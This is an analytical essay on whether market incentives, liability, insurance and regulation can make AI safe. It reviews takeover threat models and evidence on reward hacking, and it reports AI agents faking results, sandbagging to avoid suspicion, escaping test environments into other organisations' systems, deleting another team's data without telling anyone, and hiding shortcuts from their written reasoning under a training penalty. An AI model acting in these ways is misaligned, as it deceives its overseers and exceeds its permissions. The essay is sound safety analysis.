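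Once the systems improve enough to do much of scientific research, more serious problems appear. Some fake their data so that a new algorithm looks better than the old one. Others, told to make money, break into bank accounts. The companies use the same remedy as before, and the number of incidents falls again. Karnofsky imagines an executive who points to a chart of this decline and predicts that a big enough model will never have an incident. A worried colleague answers that the chart would look the same if the systems were becoming more patient and better at avoiding detection.

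Karnofsky compares an AI system that hides its bad behavior to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while his rivals failed drug tests, until investigators found that he had used drugs throughout his career. Even if a system's good behavior were genuine, people could observe it only while they were in charge. Two of King Lear's daughters were similarly loving until he gave them his kingdom. No test can safely show what a system would do if it could take control for good.

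In the story, companies keep deploying more powerful systems because they fear their competitors. By the time many people want to stop, AI systems manage fleets of military drones and companies' finances. Each time people diagnose an incident, developers have already replaced the system that caused it with a better one, and in the end AI systems run everything.

The companies in the story respond to every problem that customers or the press would notice, and that isn't enough to make AI safe. This is why the story matters for the claim that market incentives are sufficient. But a story can only show that an outcome is possible. Karnofsky thinks its details are very unlikely to come true and that his argument is not "anywhere near watertight", because training by trial and error might work as intended.

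Some of the faults also have better remedies than the ones his companies use. A reader who commented on *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* suggested having an ordinary program run each new algorithm and record the results, so that the AI system never handles the data and can't fake it. A system that only predicts share prices can't access anyone's bank account. These remedies remove the opportunity to cheat, so they don't rely on the system's honesty. They work best for narrow tasks with a clear measure of success. But customers will pay more for an agent that can run a whole business, and that agent needs access to the accounts.

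The story also assumes that safety research stays a niche activity, which has become less accurate. Wiblin, who later interviewed Karnofsky, says Karnofsky now sees a lot of concrete safety work that people with many different skills could start immediately.

### No second attempt

Markets improve products by trial and error, but after an unrecoverable catastrophe nobody can fix the next version. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for about two decades, makes this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thinks human science could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he argues that people are not on course to solve it in time on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI system could kill everyone if its alignment failed.

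Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026, in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). His main examples are space probes, which engineers can't reach to repair after launch. NASA designed its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept new software by radio. In 1982, an update meant to improve how the lander managed its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so engineers lost contact and couldn't send a fix. The Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapors had leaked and built up during 11 months of weightlessness. NASA had tested the probe on the ground and understood the physics very well. AI developers understand their models far less, and Yudkowsky expects the change from a harmless model to one that could defeat humanity to be greater than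 the change from a test chamber to space.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this reasoning in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). He points out that no existential risk allows a second attempt, including the ones nobody worries about. A small scientific experiment near a supervolcano is a critical try if it could set off an eruption, but the chance is so low that scientists reasonably go ahead. The lack of a second attempt is therefore alarming only if failure is fairly likely. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time. They landed on the moon after practicing in safer conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. AI developers can do the same by running experiments and studying takeover attempts that fail.

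Yudkowsky accepts that developers will learn something from weaker systems but denies that they will learn enough. One commenter on his 2026 essay called this a quantitative disagreement about how much of the learning carries over, and doubted that historical analogies could settle it. That seems right, because the moon landing and the Mars Observer were similar kinds of project with opposite results, so neither is much evidence about AI. The argument does establish that the usual defense of markets, that they correct their mistakes, doesn't apply to the mistake that matters most. Commercial pressure has to lead developers to the right answer while they are practicing on systems that can't yet do irreversible harm.

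### From "probably insufficient" to "almost certainly false"

Krueger argues that the market will leave too much risk, but doesn't say how much. Someone who accepts only a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe may still have enough to reject the market-sufficiency claim, because almost any gap would push the risk over that limit. But they can't be more confident in the conclusion than in the steps taken together. Someone who gives the third and fourth steps 90% each, and grants the rest, is 81% confident.

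Someone who would accept a larger risk also has to know the yearly risk, h, and how many years the gap lasts, T. The total risk is then 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. The yearly figures below are only illustrations.

| Yearly risk | 3-year gap | 10-year gap | 30-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |

All nine cases are consistent with Krueger's argument, but catastrophe is nearly certain in only one. To reach that case, a pessimist must also assume that the hard problems differ in kind from the ones companies are solving, that the gap is long, and that nothing else intervenes.

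*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, an essay from March 2026, argues that the two are different kinds of problem. Companies work on getting products to do roughly what people ask, because this is profitable, gives quick feedback and suits the skills of their staff. A superintelligence, however, could understand the experiments run on it, fake the data and defeat the experimenters. A commenter asked for evidence that current methods wouldn't carry over, suggesting that if a model trained on written principles helps to build its successors, each successor might hold those principles more firmly. The essay's author admitted that it didn't explain why each current method would fail.

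Hubinger raises a more specific concern, that market demand itself could lead to misaligned AI. Companies would pay a lot for an AI system that could run a business for years. Training a system to do this rewards it for gathering resources and influence, and could produce one that pursues its own long-term goals and pretends to be aligned to protect them. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem, higher than for any other route he considered. He still finds it the most concerning, and thinks developers have barely encountered it yet. This is a strong reason to doubt that ordinary product work is enough, but far from conclusive. He thinks aligning AI may prove as hard as the Apollo program, which succeeded, but with government funding.

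A company may be unable to solve some other problems by improving its own product. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that individually aligned systems can form a harmful collective. For example, many trading agents might each follow their owners' instructions and together cause a market crash. No single customer could prevent this by demanding a better agent. Most such failures would be recoverable, however, so the pessimist still has to explain how one could become permanent.

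The length of the gap may depend more on how many dangerous models companies release than on how many years pass. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay pointed out that if each model carries an independent risk of disaster, that risk has to fall quickly from one model to the next, or disaster becomes certain in the long run. If the nth model carries a risk of 1/n, starting with the second, the chance of surviving the first 100 models is 1%. If the risk is 1/n², the chance of survival stays above 50% however many models are released.

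The best reason to expect a short gap is that AI systems may soon do most alignment research. If good-enough alignment makes a system trustworthy enough for this work, the product that opens the gap will also help close it. Hubinger calls this "a very good plan" but doesn't want to rely on it. Aligning these systems might itself require solving some of the hard problems, and companies in a race might not give them time to finish the research.

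Government intervention could prevent the catastrophe, but it would not make the market-sufficiency claim true, because the claim excludes special regulation. The claim could still be true if defenses that companies build and sell for ordinary commercial reasons kept AI systems from ever getting the opportunity to take over. Carlsmith thinks that people should try to ensure that no single system could ever defeat everyone else, and that this may be achievable. He is less hopeful about stopping many systems that act together, because the defenses would probably depend on AI systems too.

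Karnofsky himself doesn't regard disaster as nearly certain. In *Success without dignity* he sees a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem hardly grow. But the world he was imagining, with little extra effort on safety, could still have regulation.

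## The case for markets corrected by liability, insurance and rules

When companies ignore the harm they do to outsiders, economists' standard remedy is to change the law so that the companies have to pay for it. A company that expects to pay for damage will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, and the government doesn't need to know how. People who take this middle position on AI agree with the pessimists that the market's incentives are wrong, but think lawmakers can fix them without stopping AI development.

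Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* (Institute for Law and AI, August 2026) makes the general case for markets that democracies correct. Their main historical example is Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial capitalism, such as downward pressure on wages, and predicted a crisis. The crisis didn't come, because markets adapted and democracies built welfare states and broke up monopolies like Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib think many people who predict permanent catastrophe from AI are repeating Marx's mistake of projecting a bad trend forward without accounting for how institutions would respond.

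Goldstein and Salib examine four kinds of market failure: monopoly, externalities, the cost of making deals, and neglect of the distant future. Following the economist Ronald Coase, they treat an externality as a bargain that people failed to make. Suppose an AI company expects to earn $10 billion from a risky launch, and each of the world's 8 billion people would pay $5 to prevent it. Together they could raise $40 billion, pay the company $10 billion to cancel the launch, and keep the rest. But nobody can organize a deal among 8 billion people, and each would rather let the others pay. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make bargaining cheaper, for example by checking that everyone keeps to a contract. They also think it could make harms easier to measure, and so easier to tax.

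Their argument is weaker for catastrophes we can't recover from. They say externalities almost never affect everyone everywhere, and give the risk of a car crash as an example of a local one, but extinction would affect everyone. They also value democracy because voters can remove bad leaders and reverse bad policies, but voters can't reverse a permanent loss of control. They don't try to show that safety research will be finished in time, because their paper is about which institutions suit the far future.

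Goldstein and Salib discuss the fear that people will lose control gradually as AI takes over their work. They reply that voters would demand a share of the wealth, and that a democracy could easily tax or expropriate a single company that owned all the AI labor. They would also give legal rights and duties to AI systems that have their own goals, so that the law could influence those systems' behavior directly. Both answers assume that the state can still enforce its laws against AI systems and their owners, which the pessimists doubt.

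The economist James Miller, who wrote a textbook on free markets, is less hopeful. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, he orders externalities by how hard they are to fix. A noisy bakery can compensate its neighbors. If it pollutes a whole city's air, the government has to step in, and governments in rich countries have mostly succeeded at this. Pollution that spreads around the world requires governments to cooperate, which they do badly. Externalities are also harder to fix when the benefits come now and the harm comes later, or when people disagree about whether there is any harm. The risk of extinction from AI has all three problems.

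Miller suggests letting AI companies collude, because companies that don't have to compete would innovate more slowly. A reader objected that each company would have a large incentive to cheat. The reader also thought governments might control advanced AI chips as they control plutonium, and Miller agreed that this gave some hope. Neither proposal works by making companies pay for the harm they cause. The middle position does, so it needs a legal instrument that can set a price on harm that is global, delayed and disputed.

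### Liability

Liability law makes whoever causes harm compensate the victims. Under a negligence rule, a victim has to show that the company took too little care. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. Under both rules, the company pays only after an accident, but foreseeing that cost gives it an incentive to prevent one.

A company that thinks only about money will choose the amount of safety spending, x, that minimizes:

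x + p(x) × min(H, A)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, H is the harm it would do, and A is the value of the company's assets. The company can't pay more than it has, so it counts only the smaller of H and A. Society wants to minimize x + p(x) × H. The two goals are the same if the company can pay for all the harm and the courts make it do so.

A company has less financial reason than society to prevent an accident when the damage would exceed the company's assets. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it would owe victims more than it owns. Suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of damage, the company has $20 billion, and a precaution would cut the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth $5 billion a year to society but only $100 million a year to the company. If the precaution costs $1 billion a year, the company will reject it.

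Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks which AI companies could survive a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, many startups could not, and Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. The doubt about Anthropic is now out of date, since it had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, but even that would not cover a pandemic or a war that cost trillions.

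Trout expected bankruptcy to be the main problem with AI companies' incentives but concluded that it isn't. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents. He puts more weight on the race for market share, the overconfidence of startup founders, and the fact that rivals benefit from safety research they didn't pay for. If he is right, making companies liable for more money will change their behavior less than the formula implies.

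Courts also need a victim who can identify the company responsible and prove what it did. They are better at handling a case where one AI agent deletes a database than one where millions of systems together cause harm over ten years. After extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case, so even a rich company would expect to pay nothing for causing it.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around this, in which courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident could have been much worse. Suppose an AI system copies itself to other companies' servers and does $50 million of damage before engineers stop it. If a court finds there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, it could add $1 billion in punitive damages. Companies would then have a reason to prevent this kind of accident before the first one happened. But the method depends on smaller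 accidents happening, so it would do nothing about a system that behaved well until it could take over. Courts would also have to estimate a risk that experts can't agree on.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance seems at first to make the problem worse, because a company that can pass its losses to someone else has less reason to avoid them. Economists call this moral hazard. But the insurer now has a reason to prevent the losses, and it has several ways to do so:

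- charge careful companies less
- make the company pay part of each claim
- inspect the company, and refuse to cover it if it won't adopt certain precautions
- pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules

American car insurers developed crash tests long before the government's road safety agency did, and they lobbied to make airbags compulsory. According to Trout, insurance reduces harm overall when such preventive work outweighs moral hazard.

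A premium also moves the cost of a possible disaster into the present. If a $20 billion claim has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $200 million a year, and a company with full insurance pays at least that much even if nothing goes wrong. Halving the risk saves it about $100 million a year, if the insurer notices the improvement. A company that would go bankrupt in a disaster won't buy this insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Overconfident founders won't buy enough. This is why Trout wants the law to require it.

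Trout thinks a badly written requirement would achieve little. If the law covered many companies and all sorts of minor accidents, with policies of about $100 million, insurers would exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would use captives, insurers that they own and that have little reason to challenge them. Trout would instead require only the few developers at the frontier to buy at least $2 billion of coverage against a list of catastrophic risks from a financially strong outside insurer.

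The leading companies could afford this. A premium of 10% of the policy limit would cost $200 million a year, little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Finding an insurer to sell the policy would be harder. After talking to insurers, Trout expects few or none to offer much more than $500 million of this cover. He proposes that the government encourage AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool if the companies don't. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and pay for research that benefits all of them.

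Trout discusses an objection from Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied insurance against cyberattacks. They doubt that insurers could judge which AI companies are safer. If insurers can't, they will set prices by a company's size and type of business. A company could then lower its premium by deploying fewer systems, but not by making each one safer. Trout thinks this would still help, because competition probably leads companies to deploy too much. Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information hidden.

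A single insurer that covers the whole industry might resist higher safety standards. Under a negligence rule, courts usually compare a company with the rest of its industry, so low standards across the industry mean fewer successful claims. Strict liability would remove this incentive, and Trout thinks insurance works best alongside it. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could profit from such laws, although it didn't fund his research.

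Trout accepts that nobody can insure against extinction. He expects insurance to reduce that risk indirectly, to the extent that precautions against a $10 billion accident also help prevent extinction. He doesn't say how much the two sets of precautions overlap, and insurers would have no financial reason to work on precautions that help only against extinction.

### Boilers, reactors and other precedents

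Steam boilers powered much of nineteenth-century industry, and they often exploded. In 1865, an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,000 people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the next year. Its engineers inspected the boilers it insured, and what they learned about why boilers failed helped factories choose and run safer ones. Boilers became much safer, but it's hard to say how much of the improvement was due to insurers. Steel improved over the same period, and in 1915 American engineers published a national code for building boilers, which many states later made law.

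Boilers also suited this kind of learning because there were many of them, they exploded often enough to show which designs were dangerous, and no single explosion was too large for the industry to survive.

Nuclear power is closer to AI because the worst accidents are rare and enormous. In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy insurance and limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. At first, insurers covered $60 million per accident and the government promised up to $500 million more. Now each site carries about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute. Together, the insurance and contributions come to roughly $16 billion. Because every owner would pay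 for a disaster at any plant, each has a financial reason to care how the others run theirs.

Insurers have taken the risk seriously. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the first layer of coverage, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Trout reports that the pool's ratings correlate with those of the government's regulator and the industry's own safety institute. He also describes a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident for every 400 years of reactor operation. The government's main estimate, from 1975, was one for every 20,000 years. With 100 reactors running, the insurers' figure implies an accident every 4 years, and the government's implies one every 200. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But the 1981 study came out two years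 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, so the premiums may already have reflected that accident.

This is encouraging evidence that people with money at stake can estimate a rare risk better than officials. But it doesn't show that insurance made reactors safe, because American plants also need a government license and must follow detailed safety rules. The liability limit also leaves the public to bear the worst losses. Adjusted for inflation, the insurers' maximum coverage has hardly grown since 1957. An AI law modeled on Price-Anderson would put a price on accidents that cause billions of dollars in damage, but not on those that could end human control.

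Insurers do worse with dangers they haven't imagined. Before September 11, 2001, ordinary business policies in the United States typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Cyber insurers, by contrast, knew that a large attack was possible. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused $3 billion in insured losses, but the industry's claims that year were only 32.4% of premiums. Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing a risk once they have recognized it. Insurers have now heard that AI could cause a catastrophe, but that is much less than knowing which system would cause it and how.

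### Taxes on risk and audits

A government can tax risk by estimating how much harm a company's activity is likely to do to others and charging the company that amount in advance. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, and the carbon tax is the best-known example. Such a tax doesn't require a victim or a court. Trout has proposed something similar, where the government would insure disasters too large for private insurers and charge premiums that reflect the risk. For extinction, the premium would really be a tax, since nobody could collect on the policy, but the government could spend the money on safety.

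The tax rate is hard to choose. If avoiding a 1% chance of death is again worth $100,000 a person, a company should pay $80 billion for exposing everyone to a one-in-a-million risk of death. For a one-in-a-thousand risk, it should pay $80 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year. The leading AI companies could perhaps pay the lower tax, but the higher one would amount to a ban. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of a thousand, so the effect of the tax depends almost entirely on whose estimate the government adopts.

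Independent auditors examine a company's tests and safeguards and report whether they work, but other people have to act on the report. Buyers can use it to choose a safer supplier, insurers to set premiums, and regulators to stop a release. Audits can correct a market failure, because companies have less reason to invest in safety that customers can't see. But an auditor that the company selects and pays may hesitate to criticize it. An insurer that inspects a reactor loses money if it is too lenient, whereas an auditor usually loses only some of its reputation. Auditors also can't certify what nobody knows how to measure, such as whether a very capable system is hiding its goals.

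### The law and the insurance market in December 2026

The United States has chosen voluntary audits. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page agreement's four layers of control. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and independent board members oversee the whole system. Among other things, the controls should stop models from hacking into systems when nobody intended them to. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from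 test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission.

The Accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The vice president also spoke of working with companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The government has still put some pressure on the companies. In October, its AI task force told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

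In early December the companies agreed that by December 31 each would form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee review by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet the December auditor requirement just by signing a contract.

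Some binding rules exist elsewhere. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York has passed a similar law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks to society at large, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The federal government has pushed in the other direction. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order meant to protect AI companies from the cost of complying with differing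 state laws.

Several state attorneys general have also turned to liability law, suing OpenAI and accusing it of misleading the public about how safe ChatGPT is. These suits concern harm to users, which courts handle best because victims can describe what happened to them. If the states win, companies will have more reason to protect users, but not necessarily more reason to prevent a loss of control over AI.

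The insurance market has a similar gap. Brokers told Trout that businesses' existing policies would probably cover most AI losses seen so far, such as those from invented facts and copyright violations. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from general policies, and specialists to sell separate cover. Trout's employer, for example, insures AI agents and audits them against its own safety standard. But ordinary policies almost always exclude losses from acts of war and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on each claim, so the economy is mostly uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

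### Whether this still counts as a market solution

Most of the middle position is incompatible with the claim that markets are enough, because that claim excludes special regulation. Defenders of that claim can still rely on ordinary lawsuits and any insurance that companies buy voluntarily. Trout's work is awkward for them because he favors market solutions but concludes that the most important insurance won't appear unless the law requires it.

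The Accord is harder to classify. No law compels the companies to keep their promises, and a company that wants to reassure customers might hire an auditor anyway. But all six made their promises together, under government pressure, and agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. This is coordination, which the claim excludes. If the Accord works, its success will be weak evidence of what competition alone would have achieved.

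The middle position may still be more likely than the claim it replaces, because better laws would strengthen the incentive for safety and steer more of the research toward catastrophic risks. Someone who gave each of the four parts of the market-sufficiency claim an 80% chance would give the whole claim 41%. If such laws existed, they might raise the first two parts to 95%, which would bring the total to 58%. If they thought there was an even chance of getting the laws in time, the total would be about 49%. The gain is modest because a law can make companies want a solution without making the problem easier to solve.

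Getting the laws in time may be harder for AI than it was for nuclear power. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in the same year that the first large American nuclear power plant opened, largely because utilities wouldn't build reactors without insurance. AI companies have built their most powerful systems without insurance against catastrophe, and investors have kept funding them. The industry therefore has no comparable reason to ask for such a law.

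## Whether fixing the faults customers notice also fixes the dangerous ones

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts. The most common complaint, made in about 43% of the reports, is that the agent did more than anyone asked, while 17% describe destructive actions. Only 1.2% describe tampering with tests, and 0.4% describe backdoors, which are secret ways into a program. Nobody has verified the reports. Users can report only what they notice, so the low figures may mean that hidden faults are rare or that people miss them.

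Companies have good commercial reasons to fix the faults customers often complain about, but people disagree about whether this also fixes the dangerous ones. One view, the carry-over hypothesis, is that disobedience, cheating and deception share causes, so a company that stops its agents from ignoring instructions also makes them less likely to deceive people or resist control. Another, the surface hypothesis, is that these fixes remove only the behavior people can see, while the dangerous behavior stays as common as before or becomes harder to find.

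When a fault that customers notice and a dangerous one share a cause, fixing the first also fixes the second only if the repair removes that cause. An antibiotic can bring down a fever by treating the infection, while a painkiller can bring it down and leave the infection untreated.

There is fairly good evidence that the faults occur together. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection from the testing organization METR, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its permissions and deceived someone. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case, reported by Anthropic, that combined disobedience, cheating and deception in a single task. A Claude Mythos model got hold of the task's answers without permission, then deliberately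 submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

These cases suggest that companies can still find such faults. No agent in METR's collection managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The cases don't show how often cheating leads to deception, since METR looked for serious incidents.

### Cheating as a result of bad training

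Developers train agents in environments, each made up of a task, some tools and a grader, often a program, that scores the result. For example, the task might be to repair some software until it passes a set of tests. If the grader checks only whether the tests pass, an agent can get full marks by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. When an agent does this, which is called reward hacking, training makes it more likely to do it again.

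On one view, reward hacking happens only because companies in a hurry built large numbers of training environments with mistakes in them, and models learned to exploit those mistakes. Correcting the graders would then remove the cause of the cheating. It would also be profitable, because customers don't want a coding agent that fakes its test results, and training on faulty tasks wastes expensive computing power.

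Experiments support part of this view. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier experiments with similar results. They also cite a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which trainers tell the model that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it is no longer disobedience. This can make cheating less likely to lead to other misbehavior, although models may still learn unwanted lessons.

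Such results favor the carry-over hypothesis because they trace several faults to one source that companies can control. But they show that introducing cheating introduces other faults, and removing the cheating later may not remove those faults. The results are therefore better evidence for correcting environments before training than for repairing a model after customers complain.

Correcting every environment would also be difficult. If a company has 100,000 environments, 1% of them are faulty, and its engineers find 95% of the faulty ones, 50 remain. Some tasks have no correct grader. A program can check whether software runs, but it can't easily check whether an agent managed a business for a year as its owner would have wanted. Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks like this.

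If faulty environments fully explained the cheating, clear instructions might stop much of it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a test of this by the security company Dreadnode. The company gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. In each exercise, the model had to find hidden text called a flag. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, 37.1% of the successful runs involved it. Models looked up published solutions on the internet or read the flag from the computers that ran the test. They passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly.

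Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the models' propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. This suggests that much of the cheating happened because the rules were unclear, which companies can fix cheaply. The other results fit the surface hypothesis better. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, four cheated more when told not to, and the cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's own infrastructure. But instructions don't change the model itself, so the experiment can't show whether retraining would have worked better.

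Earlier audits of similar exercises had found much less cheating. One found it in 0.3% of logs, and another in 3.4% of successful runs. The studies covered different models and exercises, so the gap isn't due only to how hard people looked. Still, a fault can be common in a test that developers rely on and receive little attention.

Some models also cheat when they understand the rules. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that every frontier model it evaluated tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but carried them out anyway. A clearer rule wouldn't have helped in those cases. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because it may have missed some cheating. It also warns that the harm could grow even if the rate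 of cheating stays the same, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

### How much models cheat in December 2026

The best public comparison of current models comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026. Its reward hacking test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each version of a scenario five times. Faisal reports that in one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

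Gray Swan tested 20 models, with results from 0.8% to 62.8%:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
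| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures support the view that companies can fix reward hacking. The models that do best on this test rarely cheat and are also among the most capable, so models don't have to cheat more as they become more capable. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't have trained their models on the exact tasks. Whatever they did to reduce cheating seems to work on at least some tasks the developers hadn't seen.

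Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter wants evidence that there is "reasonable alignment in there by default". The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reflects the same idea. Inferring high-stakes behavior from low-stakes behavior is sensible when a model cheats, but the inference is weaker when it doesn't, because visible cheating should fall once companies work on it, whether or not the repair carries over to dangerous faults. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that repairs carry over, and thinks a large fall in cheating has a 90% chance of happening if they do and an 80% chance if they only affect the surface. Seeing the fall should raise their confidence to only 53%.

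The tracker also gives a little evidence that a model's faults don't all improve together. In another Gray Swan test, attackers try to make an agent follow instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting this, but they cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Resisting outsiders and behaving honestly are different skills, though, so this doesn't show that cheating and deception have separate causes.

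The exact rankings are uncertain because the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, overlaps with the results of several other models. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Even a low rate means many incidents when people use a model heavily. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs will cheat in about 8,000 of every million runs.

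An agent that behaves well alone may also behave worse in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. In one experiment, Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as having failed review.

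Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Vaid gave agents a different problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Bad behavior in one task can therefore make bad behavior in another more likely, as the carry-over hypothesis requires. The experiments also show that catching a cheat may not be enough to stop cheating from spreading. A company could keep rejected work out of the shared record, and it would have a commercial reason to, since customers who use teams of agents want honest results. But the experiments changed what agents saw, not how developers trained them, and Vaid measured only further cheating. They therefore don't show that cheating leads to behavior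 that is more dangerous, or that fixing the cheating prevents such behavior.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This helps developers find faults, since a model that is about to cheat often writes that it will. But the reasoning stays useful only if training doesn't reward the model for changing what it writes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. During training, words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

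Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. It would have mentioned 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end. Someone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in its written reasoning would report a 10% improvement, although the model was taking 26% more shortcuts and the number it left unmentioned had risen from 11 to 46. This calculation is rough because the 26% refers to signs of shortcuts, not a direct count.

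In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run.

This result supports the surface hypothesis more directly than any other here. Wentworth and Karnofsky's argument about concealment was theoretical, but in this case ordinary training produced something like it. This didn't require a plan to deceive anyone, because training penalized open discussion of shortcuts and so made it less frequent.

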